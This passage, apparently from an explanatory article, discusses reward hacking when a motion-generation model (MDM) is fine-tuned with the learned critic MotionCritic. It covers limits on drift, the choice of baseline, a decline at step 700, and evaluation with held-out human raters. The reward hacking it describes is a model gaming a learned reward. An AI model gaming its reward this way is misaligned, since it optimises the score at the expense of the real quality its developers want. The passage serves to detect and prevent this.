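A strong limit delays the fault and keeps it rare, but it doesn't correct the reward. It also holds back real improvements that raise the reward by the same amount, because the formula treats all reward alike.

The baseline for measuring drift also matters. The fine-tuning with MotionCritic compared each motion with the one from the previous step, which discourages sudden changes but lets small ones add up. Ordinary training on recorded motion also pulled the generator back towards the data, but this and the step-by-step comparison didn't prevent the decline at step 700. Comparing motions with those from the original generator would have limited the total change.

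None of these measures shows whether the training has worked. To find out, developers need to test the model with people whose choices were not used in training. They should ask these people to judge naturalness with the prompt hidden and fit with the prompt shown, since the volunteers who judged the tuned MDM could assess only naturalness. The test should include some of the highest-scoring clips, where reward hacking is most likely to appear, as well as a random sample. The clips should also be shown from views not used in training.

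Such a test loses its independence if developers use it repeatedly. If they show ten versions of a generator to the same panel and keep the one it likes best, the panel's rating of that version will probably be too favourable. They then need new viewers and new prompts for the final comparison.
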